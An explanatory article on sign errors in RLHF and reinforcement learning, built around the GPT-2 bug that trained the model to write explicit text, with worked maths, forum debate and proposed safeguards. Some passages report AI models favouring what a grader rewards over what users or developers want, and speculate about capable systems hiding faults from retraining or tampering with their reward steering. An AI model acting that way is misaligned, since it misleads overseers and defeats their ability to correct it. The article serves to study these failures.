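GPT-2 gives a probability to every possible next token and writes by drawing tokens at random according to those probabilities. The researchers wanted it to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. They trained a version with 774 million parameters further on a large collection of books and kept a fixed copy of the result, called $\rho$. Each passage was 32 to 64 tokens long, and the model added 24 more.

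Human labellers saw four continuations of a passage and picked the most positive one. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give each continuation $y$ a score $r(y)$. The researchers scaled the scores so that those of $\rho$'s continuations had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They also told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to pick it even if its attitude was positive.

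The model in training, $\pi$, started as a copy of $\rho$. For a given passage, its reward was

$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The second term is the KL penalty. Averaging the logarithm over the continuations that $\pi$ generates gives the KL divergence between the two models. This is zero when they assign the same probabilities and grows as $\pi$ moves away from $\rho$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

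Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. It is also part of the task, since the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to control theory and credits Ziegler and colleagues with an early use of it for language models. The objective is still used, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the typical form for training on human feedback.

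### What happened

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model kept writing natural language while training pushed it towards the continuations people liked least. It quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the prompt.

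The labellers had instructions to give explicit text the lowest ratings, so once the sign changed, a model meant to write happy continuations got the largest reward for explicit text rather than for sad text.

More human feedback would not have corrected the error. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected new ratings throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. If the faulty run did the same, each low rating for explicit text made the reward model better at recognising such text, and the reversed sign then gave GPT-2 a stronger incentive to write it.

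The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, could have prevented it by allowing any labeller to halt training. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the same work, gives an almost identical account. The accident became an example in a 2020 debate about sign errors in more capable systems, which the next section covers.

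### How two reversals could leave the penalty intact

Neither account includes the faulty code, so what follows is a reconstruction from a few sentences. If the bug had simply reversed all of $R$, the model would have received

$$-r(y) + \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

This pays the model for moving away from $\rho$, and so for writing things that GPT-2 would hardly ever write. The text stayed natural, so the KL term must have changed sign a second time:

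$$-\left[r(y) + \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right] = -r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The plus sign inside the bracket reverses the KL term, and the minus sign in front of the bracket reverses both the KL term and the score $r$. The KL term therefore remains a penalty, and the net effect is to reverse only $r$.

Jai and Writer reach the same interpretation in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a script for an educational video. They suggest that someone deleted one minus sign in code that the program used for both the penalty and the total. That would explain how one bug caused two reversals, but they acknowledge that OpenAI has never published the details.

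Sign errors like this are easy to make. OpenAI's code adds the KL term to the score, so the term needs a minus sign. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a detailed guide to that code, leaves the minus sign out of its worked example. The continuation in the example scores 0.4, and its log-ratios add up to 0.26. With $\beta = 0.15$, the correct total is 0.36, but the printed formula gives 0.44 and so rewards the model for drifting from the original model. The mistake is probably only in the text, because the guide's program closely reproduced OpenAI's results.

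Ziegler and colleagues also left a minus sign out of their printed formula for the reward model's loss. A reward model trained to minimise the printed formula would give the lowest scores to the continuations that labellers preferred.

### Four combinations of signs

To see what each sign does, we can work out which policy has the highest average reward. With both signs correct, training maximises

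$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

where the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero, so

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that enforces the constraint. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the best policy:

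$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score, and the constant $Z$ makes the results add up to 1.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as an update of beliefs, in which $\rho$ is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence. Reversing the score replaces the evidence with its reciprocal but leaves the prior unchanged. Similarly, the agent with reversed utilities in the penicillin example kept its original probabilities.

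If the KL term has the wrong sign, the formula no longer gives the best policy. Spreading probability over several continuations now lowers the reward, so the best policy puts all the probability on one. This is the continuation with the highest sum of its score (with whichever sign the bug gives it) and $\beta\log\frac{1}{\rho(y)}$. The second term is largest for the text that is least likely under $\rho$.

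Suppose a passage has four possible continuations.

| Continuation | Probability under $\rho$ (approximate) | Score $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.6 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0 |
| Explicit | 0.1 | −1 |
| Gibberish | 0.000001 | 0 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policies are:

| Sign of score | Sign of KL term | Cheerful | Neutral | Explicit | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 93.4% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 0.00002% |
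| Reversed | Correct | 7.2% | 26.8% | 66.0% | 0.00009% |
| Correct | Reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Reversed | Reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second row matches the accident, because a KL term that changes sign twice ends up with the correct sign. That row gives the explicit continuation 66%, while OpenAI's model wrote only explicit text, but a weaker KL penalty removes much of this difference. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's code started with $\beta = 0.15$ on this kind of task, and at that value the explicit continuation would get 99.6%.

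In the last two rows, gibberish gets a bonus of $0.5 \times 13.8 = 6.9$ for being unlikely, while no score exceeds 1. The imbalance could be far greater in a real model. If each of the 24 tokens in a continuation had a probability of one in a million, the KL term would add about 50 to the reward at $\beta = 0.15$, while scores typically differ by about 1.

The table shows which policy scores highest under each objective, but training may not find that policy. Even with correct signs, Ziegler and colleagues saw a significant gap between their trained policies and the best one after 2 million continuations, though more training largely closed it.

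With the KL term reversed, every policy that always writes the same continuation is a local optimum, because any small amount of variety loses more reward than it can gain. Suppose both signs are reversed and a learner starts from $\rho$, with a separate logit for each of the four continuations. It would settle on the explicit one, because it would hardly ever try the gibberish. A real language model can produce many more unlikely continuations. Training on 2 million continuations involves 48 million tokens, so a token with a one-in-a-million chance at each step would appear about 48 times.

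### How much room the penalty left

The KL penalty was working, but it was loose enough to let the model specialise in text that GPT-2 would rarely have produced. In the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence at about 10 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If explicit text makes up a fraction $q$ of what $\rho$ would write, a model that writes only explicit text but is otherwise unchanged has a divergence of $\log(1/q)$. That is 6.9 nats when $q$ is one in 1,000, and it reaches 10 only when $q$ is about one in 22,000.

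The automatic adjustment of $\beta$ also depends on the sign. When the divergence was at least 20% above its target, the program raised $\beta$ by 2% at each update. With the correct sign, this pulls the model back towards $\rho$. If the KL term had changed sign only once, each increase would have rewarded the model more for moving away from $\rho$. That reward could have doubled every 35 updates, in a run of nearly 2,000 updates.

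### Training without a penalty

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model with no KL penalty. The score had its correct sign and came from a program that estimated how likely a product review was to be positive. For three unrelated passages, the model wrote the same nonsense: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The program gave such text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

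Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus made the samples more varied but no more sensible, with text such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Their average score was just as high.

These samples support the claim that the penalty kept the faulty model's text natural. They do not directly test a reversed penalty, because the gibberish here came from exploiting errors in the scoring program. A reversed penalty would reward gibberish even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

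Korbak and colleagues add that, even without such mistakes, training on the score alone tends to make the model produce a single output. If one continuation has the highest score, the best policy always produces it, and perfect exploration would not change that.

Some newer systems omit the KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several studies that report better performance with $\beta$ set to zero. If someone reversed the reward in such a system, there would be no KL term to keep its text natural. Even with the correct sign, a KL term can disrupt training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that some common ways of coding it produce the wrong gradient on average, which can make training unstable or cause it to collapse.

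### What kept the model varying its output

The KL penalty matters for exploration because it contains an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two parts:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi,\rho) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\rho(y)$$

The first part, the entropy $H(\pi)$, rewards variety. The second rewards text to which the original model assigns high probability, and the experiment with only an entropy bonus lacked this part. In the accident both parts kept their proper sign, so varied output was still rewarded even though the task reward was reversed. If the KL term had changed sign only once, the entropy bonus would have become a penalty on variety.

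In the four-continuation example, reversing only the score makes the best policy more varied, raising its entropy from 0.26 to 0.82 nats, even though the incentive for variety is unchanged. With correct signs, the score favours the continuation that was already the most common, so the probabilities become concentrated. The reversed score works against the original probabilities, and the two partly balance.

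This incentive also does little to make a model try anything new. The formula for the best policy implies that

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

so two continuations with equal scores keep their original odds. Neutral text is 300,000 times as likely as gibberish under $\rho$, and it stays so whether or not the score is reversed. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that lowering $\beta$ does not help a rare solution catch up with a common one that scores equally well. When scores differ, a low $\beta$ can leave nearly all the probability on one solution.

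The penalty can still preserve variety that a model already has but lower its accuracy, as in Cui and colleagues' experiments. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) adds that the penalty preserves variety only if the original model is reasonably capable.

Reversing the reward changed which samples training reinforced, but it did not directly change the random sampling. At each update, the program randomly drew 1,024 continuations and made those with higher rewards more likely. If one in 1,000 continuations was explicit at the start, the first batch would have about a 64% chance of containing at least one. The reversed reward would then reinforce it, and later batches would contain more.

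This is across-episode exploration, which the training algorithm carries out. GPT-2 had little opportunity to explore within an episode, because while writing its 24 tokens it received no new information except the words it had just written, and the score came only at the end.

The accident is therefore good evidence that optimisation can work just as well after the task reward is reversed, if the other parts of the training keep their proper signs. It is not evidence that an agent's own instrumental goals survive such a reversal, because the incentive to vary the output came from the researchers' training program. Nothing in the account suggests that GPT-2 explored as a means to a goal of its own.

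## How the outcome depends on which sign is flipped and when

In *Open & Welcome Thread* (August 2020), on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter called Anirandis worried that a sign error like the one in the GPT-2 accident could make a more advanced AI seek an outcome worse than human extinction. Another commenter, Dach, replied that most sign errors would lead to something strange instead of the worst possible result. Dach compared them with bugs in a program that ranks comments. If the program sorts in the wrong direction, the worst-rated comments appear at the top. If it subtracts a point for each upvote, comments that nobody has voted on appear at the top.

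Dach's main example was exploration. Machine learning systems often need a separate incentive to try new strategies, and an advanced AI might need one until it was clever enough to explore as a means to its goals. Dach argued that if an error reversed this incentive, the AI would be useless rather than malevolent, because it would avoid new strategies, including any that might repair the fault or stop people from turning it off. Anirandis answered that GPT-2 had kept trying new strategies after its reward changed sign.

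Both could be right because they were discussing different signs. Dach meant the sign of the exploration bonus, and agreed that an AI with only its goal reversed would pursue the new goal about as intelligently as before. The GPT-2 bug in effect reversed only the task reward and left the random sampling and the KL penalty in place.

### Four combinations of signs

A gambling machine with four arms shows how much this matters. The arms always pay 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 1, in that order, but the agent doesn't know this and starts with an estimate of 0 for each. On every turn, it pulls the arm with the highest total of

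$$Q(a) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(a)+1}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n(a)$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it. If arms tie, the agent pulls the one that comes first.

An untried arm has a total of 1. The first arm's total falls to $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ after three pulls and to 0.947 after four, so the agent tries the second arm on its fifth pull. By the seventh pull, it has found the arm that gives a reward of 1, and it keeps pulling that arm.

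If the bonus is reversed, the agent subtracts the second term, so an untried arm has a total of −1. After one pull, the first arm's total is $0.5 - 0.707 = -0.207$. The penalty shrinks with each further pull, so this total rises while the untried arms stay at −1, and the agent never tries another arm.

| Sign of task reward | Sign of bonus | Arms the agent tries | Arm it settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
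| Correct | Correct | All four, by the 7th pull | Pays 1, the best |
| Correct | Reversed | Only the first | Pays 0.5 |
| Reversed | Correct | All four, by the 4th pull | Pays 0, the worst |
| Reversed | Reversed | The first two | Pays 0.2 |

In this example, the sign of the task reward determines what the agent looks for, and the sign of the bonus determines how thoroughly it looks.

### A reversed bonus

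With the payoffs in the table, an agent without any bonus would also stay on the first arm, because 0.5 is better than an estimate of 0. A reversed bonus is worse than none when the first arm has a small negative payoff. If that payoff were −0.1 per pull, an agent without a bonus would leave after one pull. An agent with a reversed bonus would stay permanently, because its total of −0.807 is still above −1. It would stay for any loss smaller than about 0.29 per pull.

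A reversed entropy bonus can have a similar effect. In the earlier two-action case, the bonus sped up the growth of a rare but better action. With its sign reversed, the growth rate is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2\left[\Delta - \tau\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

If the better action's advantage $\Delta$ and the bonus weight $\tau$ are both 0.1, the bracket is negative whenever $p$ is below 27%. Training then pushes the probability of the better action towards zero, even though it still earns more task reward.

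An agent can fail merely because it lacks a novelty bonus. In one set of tasks with penalties, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) found that agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while agents with a novelty bonus first reached it within a few thousand. One of the two bonuses tested was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so that bonus didn't work simply by outweighing the penalty. The experiment didn't reverse the bonus, but a penalty for novelty would be unlikely to have helped agents that were already failing.

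A capable planner might explore despite a reversed bonus. In the earlier example with one known and one unknown arm, testing the unknown arm once gained $(N-4)/30$ over $N$ pulls. If a reversed bonus subtracted 1 from the reward for that test, the test would still be worthwhile with more than 34 pulls. Dach's prediction therefore fits a system that still depends on the bonus better than it fits one that can calculate the value of information. Dach expected designers to make the bonus switch itself off once a system could do that calculation.

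### A reversed task reward, alone or with the bonus

When only the task reward changes sign, the agent finds the worst arm and tries all four arms sooner than before. It tries them sooner because untried arms start with an estimate of 0 and every reversed payoff is 0 or less, so an untried arm looks at least as good as any the agent has tried. Even without a bonus, the agent would leave the first arm after one pull and settle on the arm that pays 0.

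When both signs change, the agent leaves the first arm for the second and stays there. The second arm's total is $-0.2 - 0.707 = -0.907$, which is above the −1 of the untried arms, so the agent never finds the arm with a reward of 0. It settles on the first arm with a low enough reward, just as a learner without a bonus may settle on the first tolerable strategy it finds.

This gives some support to Dach's view that many sign errors fall short of the worst outcome. But counting the kinds of error doesn't show how often each occurs, and the GPT-2 bug produced the combination that makes the search for the worst result effective. A search that stops early may already have done serious harm. If the flipped term is a KL penalty, the result may be gibberish, as described earlier.

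### Reversed updates to the reward model

An error can also reverse the updates of a reward model while it is learning from people's choices. Suppose people prefer one text to another, and let $d$ be the preferred text's score minus the other's. In the simplest case, where training changes $d$ directly, a correct update and a reversed one give

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = \sigma(-d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dd}{dt} = -\sigma(-d)$$

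where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Correct updates become smaller as the model grows more certain of the right answer. Starting from 0, the gap is about 4.6 after 100 time units. Reversed updates become larger as the model gets the answer more wrong, and after 100 units the gap is about −99.

Swapping the labels on the comparisons would be a milder error, giving a gap of −4.6. Reversed updates therefore teach an exaggerated version of the opposite preference. Unless the designers rescale the scores, the resulting large gaps could outweigh a KL penalty.

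If the error starts after 100 units of correct training, the gap between the two texts' scores takes another 100 units to shrink to zero. The model ranks the texts correctly until then, and afterwards ranks the wrong one higher. A longer period of correct training therefore leaves more time to notice the fault. If another bug reverses the score on its way to the policy, the two errors together restore the score's sign but not its size.

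Anirandis thought reversed updates would be harder to prevent than a flipped bit in a stored utility function, which error-correcting memory could catch. That seems right, because such memory only protects data from corruption, and reversed updates may come from a mistake in the program itself. Dach described a different error, in which the sign flips on the AI's incentive to keep its reward model learning. The AI would then stop the reward model from learning and pursue whatever imperfect goal it held at that moment.

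### Systems that change at once

How soon behaviour changes depends on how the system uses its reward. A planner that consults its reward function will change its behaviour at once, but some systems can also do so without planning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that first learn about their environment, then accept a new reward function without further training. One design stores the expected amounts $\psi$ of various features for each policy it knows. A list of weights $w$ represents the reward function, and the value of a policy is $\psi^\top w$.

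Suppose the parcel robot knows three policies, and a delivery is worth 1 and a broken window −2.

| Policy | Deliveries | Broken windows | Value | Value after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 5 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break windows | 0 | 4 | −8 | 8 |

As soon as the weights change sign, the robot starts breaking windows, which it can do only because it has already learned how. If it knew only the first two policies, it would wait. Reversing the task reward cannot undo what the robot learned by exploring before it had that reward.

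In animals, the sign of a single reward can flip naturally. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes and come to dislike a cue that predicts one. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes the cue becoming attractive when a rat's body runs short of sodium. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds that an animal's response to salt can reverse even if it has never been short of sodium before and has had no chance to relearn the value of salt. The animal still knows what predicts salt and can use that knowledge immediately after the flip.

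### Frozen policies that can still respond

A trained policy that no longer learns and gets no information about its reward won't respond if the reward's sign is flipped. This follows from Alex Turner's point in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward usually affects a policy only through training updates.

In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern objects that training can produce a policy that does track reward. Suppose a network learns to pull the left of two arms, and then the arms swap payoffs. A simple network with frozen weights keeps pulling the left arm. A network with memory that takes its past rewards as input may pull the left arm about five more times, then switch without further training.

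According to Gwern, the second network has learned something like Bayesian reasoning about whether a swap has happened. If a good arm gives a reward 80% of the time and a bad one 20%, each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 4, so five failures in a row raise odds of 1 to 1,000 to about even. If the network had an input showing which arm was better, it could switch without any failures.

With payoffs of 0 and 1, swapping the arms turns each reward $r$ into $1-r$, which favours the same choices as $-r$. But this comparison applies only if the network receives rewards of 0 and 1 as input. If an error gave it rewards of −1, which never occurred in training, its response would be harder to predict. If the reward goes only to the training program, the network has no reward input to respond to.

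Beliefs about reward can also change behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a coding feature $f$ while the company's leaders want its opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. They measured

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

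where $G$ is what the grader rewards, $D$ is what the leaders want, and each rate compares how often the model's code shows $f$ with how often it shows the opposite. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

When they applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. The gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. In one example, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

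A model like this might respond to a reversed reward as soon as it read about the reversal, before any update, but a silent bug would give it nothing to read. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, since Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

### Policies that are still training

If a policy is still learning after a flip, training must first undo what it learned before. Suppose training has raised the probability of the better of two actions from 0.5 to 0.999. By the earlier formula, with an advantage of 1, this takes 1,013 time units. After the flip, the other action is better but has a probability of only 0.001, and making the two equally likely takes another 1,013 units.

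The two times match because reversing the whole objective makes exact gradient training run backwards along the path it took. Real training uses random samples, so it won't retrace that path exactly. Still, a longer period of correct training will tend to leave a more persistent habit.

A policy adapts to a flipped reward much more easily when the flip is there from the start. Mei and colleagues prove that a policy which begins with equal probabilities for $K$ actions falls short of the best reward by at most $5K^2/t$ after $t$ steps. For ten actions, the shortfall is at most 0.05 after 10,000 steps. The same bound holds if each reward $r$, which lies between 0 and 1, is replaced by $1-r$. OpenAI's run seems to have had the bug from the start. GPT-2 already had tendencies from its earlier training on text, but it hadn't yet learned to write happy continuations.

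A complete reversal also removes one of the traps described earlier. In Mei and Osband's analysis, worse actions help keep a policy stuck on a mediocre action by making it look good in comparison. If a policy has settled on the best action when the sign flips, that action becomes the worst. No other action can make it look good, so every alternative helps the policy escape.

The policy may still get stuck on an action that isn't the best. Suppose that rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 change sign while the policy nearly always takes the first action. The third action is now the best, with a reward of -0.1. But if the second action is more than nine times as likely as the third, its logit grows faster at first, and the policy may get stuck on it.

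An entropy bonus with the correct sign speeds up the change in behavior after the task reward is flipped. With an advantage of 1 and a bonus weight of 0.2, it keeps the probability of the rarer of two actions from falling below 0.0067, however long training lasts. After the flip, it also helps that action recover.

| Training before and after the flip | Probability of the rare action at the flip | Time to reach 0.5 afterwards |
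|---|---|---|
| No bonus, long training | 0.001 | 1,013 |
| No bonus, shorter training | 0.0067 | 158 |
| Bonus weight of 0.2, training of any length | 0.0067 or higher | 90 or less |

An incentive that designers add to help a system find better strategies therefore also helps it adopt a reversed goal.

If the error reverses the bonus too, the policy may not change at all. When the rare action has a probability of 0.0067, the reversed task reward pushes that probability up exactly as hard as the reversed bonus pushes it down. This balance is unstable, so a little noise toward the rare action starts the change, while a little noise away from it makes the old behavior permanent.

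### Byrnes's three scenarios

Steven Byrnes considered the same question for a brain-like AI. In his model, a large learning module starts from random settings and learns to do everything intelligent that the AI does. A smaller module, written by hand, steers it, mainly by sending it rewards. Byrnes considered errors in the steering, both at the start of training and once the system is capable, and errors in the learning module's own values.

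Byrnes expects the system probably wouldn't work at all if the steering module's effect were reversed from the start. In his account of human babies, the corresponding part of the brain directs attention to speech, which is why babies learn to model speech and not the details of birdsong. Even if a system with reversed steering learned something, it would misbehave in obvious ways while it still knew very little.

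This assumes that the error reverses every steering signal, including those for attention and curiosity, as when both signs change on the four-armed machine. If the error reversed only the signals used to score the task, the system would still attend to speech and could become as capable as one with correct steering. Its early behaviour might be obviously wrong, but Byrnes's reason for expecting it to fail would no longer apply.

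An error that reversed only the curiosity signal would probably do the most damage early. Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem* that a brain-like AI may need a built-in curiosity drive to become capable, but designers can probably turn it off later, which should eventually improve performance. He also warns against leaving it on too long, because an AI with enough curiosity about the digits of π might want to cover the Earth with computers to calculate more of them.

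If the steering reverses when the system is already capable, Byrnes expects a gradual change. He compares it to someone who has always loved beer and suddenly finds it awful. That person would probably stop drinking it, but would also wonder what was going on. Byrnes imagines a system with 100,000 concepts, each with its own record of how rewarding it is. The steering module might rewrite one or two of these records per step, so rewriting them all would take at least 50,000 steps. Meanwhile the system would keep most of its old goals, and might shut itself down, email its programmers or tamper with the steering to avoid becoming what it still saw as a monster.

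Byrnes suggests designing the system to stop and alert its programmers when its goals conflict like this. Anirandis objects that a person who hated beer and suddenly began to like it would probably just keep drinking. The rats that need salt are also a difficulty for this proposal, because the cue's value changes without relearning. The transition is likely to be gradual if the system rewrites stored values piece by piece, but if it works out values from its current rewards, it may have little time to raise an alarm.

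In Byrnes's remaining scenario, the steering is correct but the learning module's stored values are reversed. He argues that the module uses the same store for means and ends, so a sudden flip would also make the means unattractive. The system would find it aversive to have a clever idea or understand something. Byrnes expects the system to become remarkably ineffective.

A stored value that changes sign differs from the correct value for a reversed reward. If $V_\pi(s)$ is the value of a situation under policy $\pi$, the two are

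$$-\max_\pi V_\pi(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi\big[-V_\pi(s)\big] = -\min_\pi V_\pi(s)$$

Suppose the parcel robot has found a floor plan. Under the original reward, the plan's best use is making deliveries, which gives it a value of 0.8. Its worst use is finding windows to break, which is worth −2. After the reward changes sign, a robot that recalculates values the plan at 2 and reads it. A robot that only flips the sign of its stored value values the plan at −0.8 and avoids it. This second robot is worse at pursuing the reversed goal because it avoids a plan that is useful for both goals.

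This resembles a reversed exploration bonus, even if the designers never added a bonus. It happens only if the error affects stored values directly. If only the task reward changed, the stored value of having ideas could survive as long as ideas kept bringing reward. Anirandis again mentioned GPT-2, and Byrnes replied that GPT-2 doesn't have this kind of architecture. Its random sampling doesn't depend on assigning a value to exploration.

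With correct steering, further learning could repair the stored values. If each try closes a tenth of the gap, as in the earlier Q-learning example, a value that has changed sign returns to zero after about seven tries. But the system avoids the things it would have to try, so Byrnes doubts that it could recover without a lot of corrective feedback.

### Safeguards and their weak points

One proposal is to give a reversed system something harmless to seek. Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, considers the utility function

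$$U = V + W$$

Here $V$ represents human values, and $W$ makes some trivial event, such as writing a particular string on a piece of paper, count as the worst thing that could happen. If an error turns $U$ into $-U$, the AI covers the universe with such pieces of paper. That would be a catastrophe, but no worse than extinction. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AI would also threaten to make these pieces of paper rather than to harm people.

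Yudkowsky points out that this wouldn't work as it stands. The AI could notice that the event is likely to happen only because its utility function includes it, so it would have a reason to leave $W$ out of any successor it built. He suggests choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, and giving it a weight that justifies only a little effort to prevent it. Anirandis also raises the possibility that an error might reverse $V$ alone. The AI would then maximise $W - V$, and $W$ would give no protection.

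Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, proposed multiplying instead of adding. Let $U$ lie between 0 and 1, and let $X$ be a trivial feature of the world that the AI can easily set to 1 or −1. An AI that maximises $XU$ sets $X$ to 1 and maximises $U$. If the sign of $XU$ is flipped, the AI sets $X$ to −1 and still maximises $U$. This protects against a flip of the whole product, but not against an error inside $U$ that gives good outcomes low values and bad outcomes high ones.

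Armstrong later suggested making $X$ a historical fact, fixed soon after someone switches the AI on. That would weaken the protection. If $X$ is fixed at 1, a reversed AI maximises $-U$, which is highest when $U$ is 0. Anirandis thought the AI could then kill everyone, though not do anything worse.

Yudkowsky prefers to keep an AI's design far from any design that would seek an outcome worse than extinction. An early system would have a limited task and no full description of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. Flipping the sign of its objective couldn't make it pursue those outcomes, because it would lack the information to identify them. If the system learned from human labels, people could give a single label to everything as bad as death or worse.

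The GPT-2 accident illustrates the idea on a small scale. Because OpenAI's instructions singled out explicit text for the lowest ratings, the reversed training favoured it. If labellers had given every unwanted text the same low rating, the reversed training would have done less to favour explicit text over merely sad text. But a system with such coarse ratings can't choose the less bad of two bad options. Yudkowsky also concludes that early systems shouldn't try to learn human values in general, which rules out some other approaches to safety.

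Monitoring can protect any design if someone can halt training in time. In *Open & Welcome Thread*, Anirandis argued that developers would watch an important system around the clock, and that a sign error would be easier to spot than most bugs. Gwern replied that organisations with careful developers, automated tests and other checks still have disasters, because every check fails sometimes. A programmer might reverse the meaning of a flag in a database while a deployed system is still learning from it. Some errors also happen too fast for people to catch. By Gwern's recollection, the game-playing system AlphaZero trained in about two hours.

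Byrnes adds that the usual method of fixing agents will eventually stop working. Researchers now train a system, then turn it off and change the reward if they don't like what it does. A sufficiently capable planner could anticipate this and hide the problem. A flip early in training is therefore easier to correct, even though the policy may adopt the reversed goal sooner.

The measurements needed to detect a flipped sign depend on which sign is flipped. If the task reward is reversed, the reward used in training rises as it would in a healthy run, so people need to read the outputs or check them with a separate scoring program. If the bonus is reversed, the task reward may stop improving. This looks like an ordinary local optimum, so the designers might increase the weight of the bonus, which would make the problem worse.

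## Experiments with reversed, random and wrong rewards

Since the GPT-2 accident, researchers have corrupted rewards on purpose. Some experiments put the false rewards only in the model's prompt and keep its weights fixed, and reversing the reward had little effect in these. Other experiments train the model on the false rewards, which changes its weights, and there reversing the reward had a large effect.

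### False rewards in a model's prompt

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) had language models attempt the same task repeatedly. Before each attempt, the model could read up to ten of its earlier attempts, each followed by its reward. On two of the three benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the models write short programs, and the reward is the share of tests that the program passes. The third, ScienceWorld, is a text simulation of school science tasks.

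In the reversed condition, a program that had passed 90% of its tests appeared with a score of 10%, and vice versa. The main runs used Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 40 tasks from each benchmark. The model made 50 attempts at each programming task and 10 at each ScienceWorld task.

With reversed rewards, the model still did much better on all three benchmarks than it did with no record to read. On the programming tasks, it scored only slightly below the run with true rewards. Removing the rewards and showing only the attempts gave about the same improvement as true rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, true rewards were ahead by 0.014 on MBPP+ and 0.037 on HumanEval+, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% interval for HumanEval+ runs from −0.056 to 0.130, so true rewards may still help a little.

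Kwon and colleagues then gave six models a fixed set of five earlier attempts and changed only the rewards. In 213 of 360 model-problem pairs, the earlier attempts and their rewards brought no gain. In 133, random or reversed rewards did at least as well as true ones, and in only 14 did true rewards beat both. The 14 is hard to interpret because ties count against the true rewards. If the rewards made no difference and there were no ties, true rewards would come first in about a third of the 147 pairs with a gain, so ties were probably common.

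The researchers also measured how often the model repeated itself, which comes closer to measuring exploration. They counted a program as a repeat if it had the same structure as one of ten attempts in the record.

| What the model read | Repeats of any attempt | Repeats of the worst attempt | Repeats of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 16.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 34.3% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
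| Attempts with true rewards | 30.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Attempts with reversed rewards | about 29.5% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Attempts all marked 0 | about 27.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The first row shows how often the model writes one of these programs without having seen it. Reversing the rewards changed which attempt the model tended to copy, but barely changed how much it copied overall. The model kept repeating attempts even when all of them had a score of 0. The copying rate also stayed at about 30% when the model was explicitly told to try something different.

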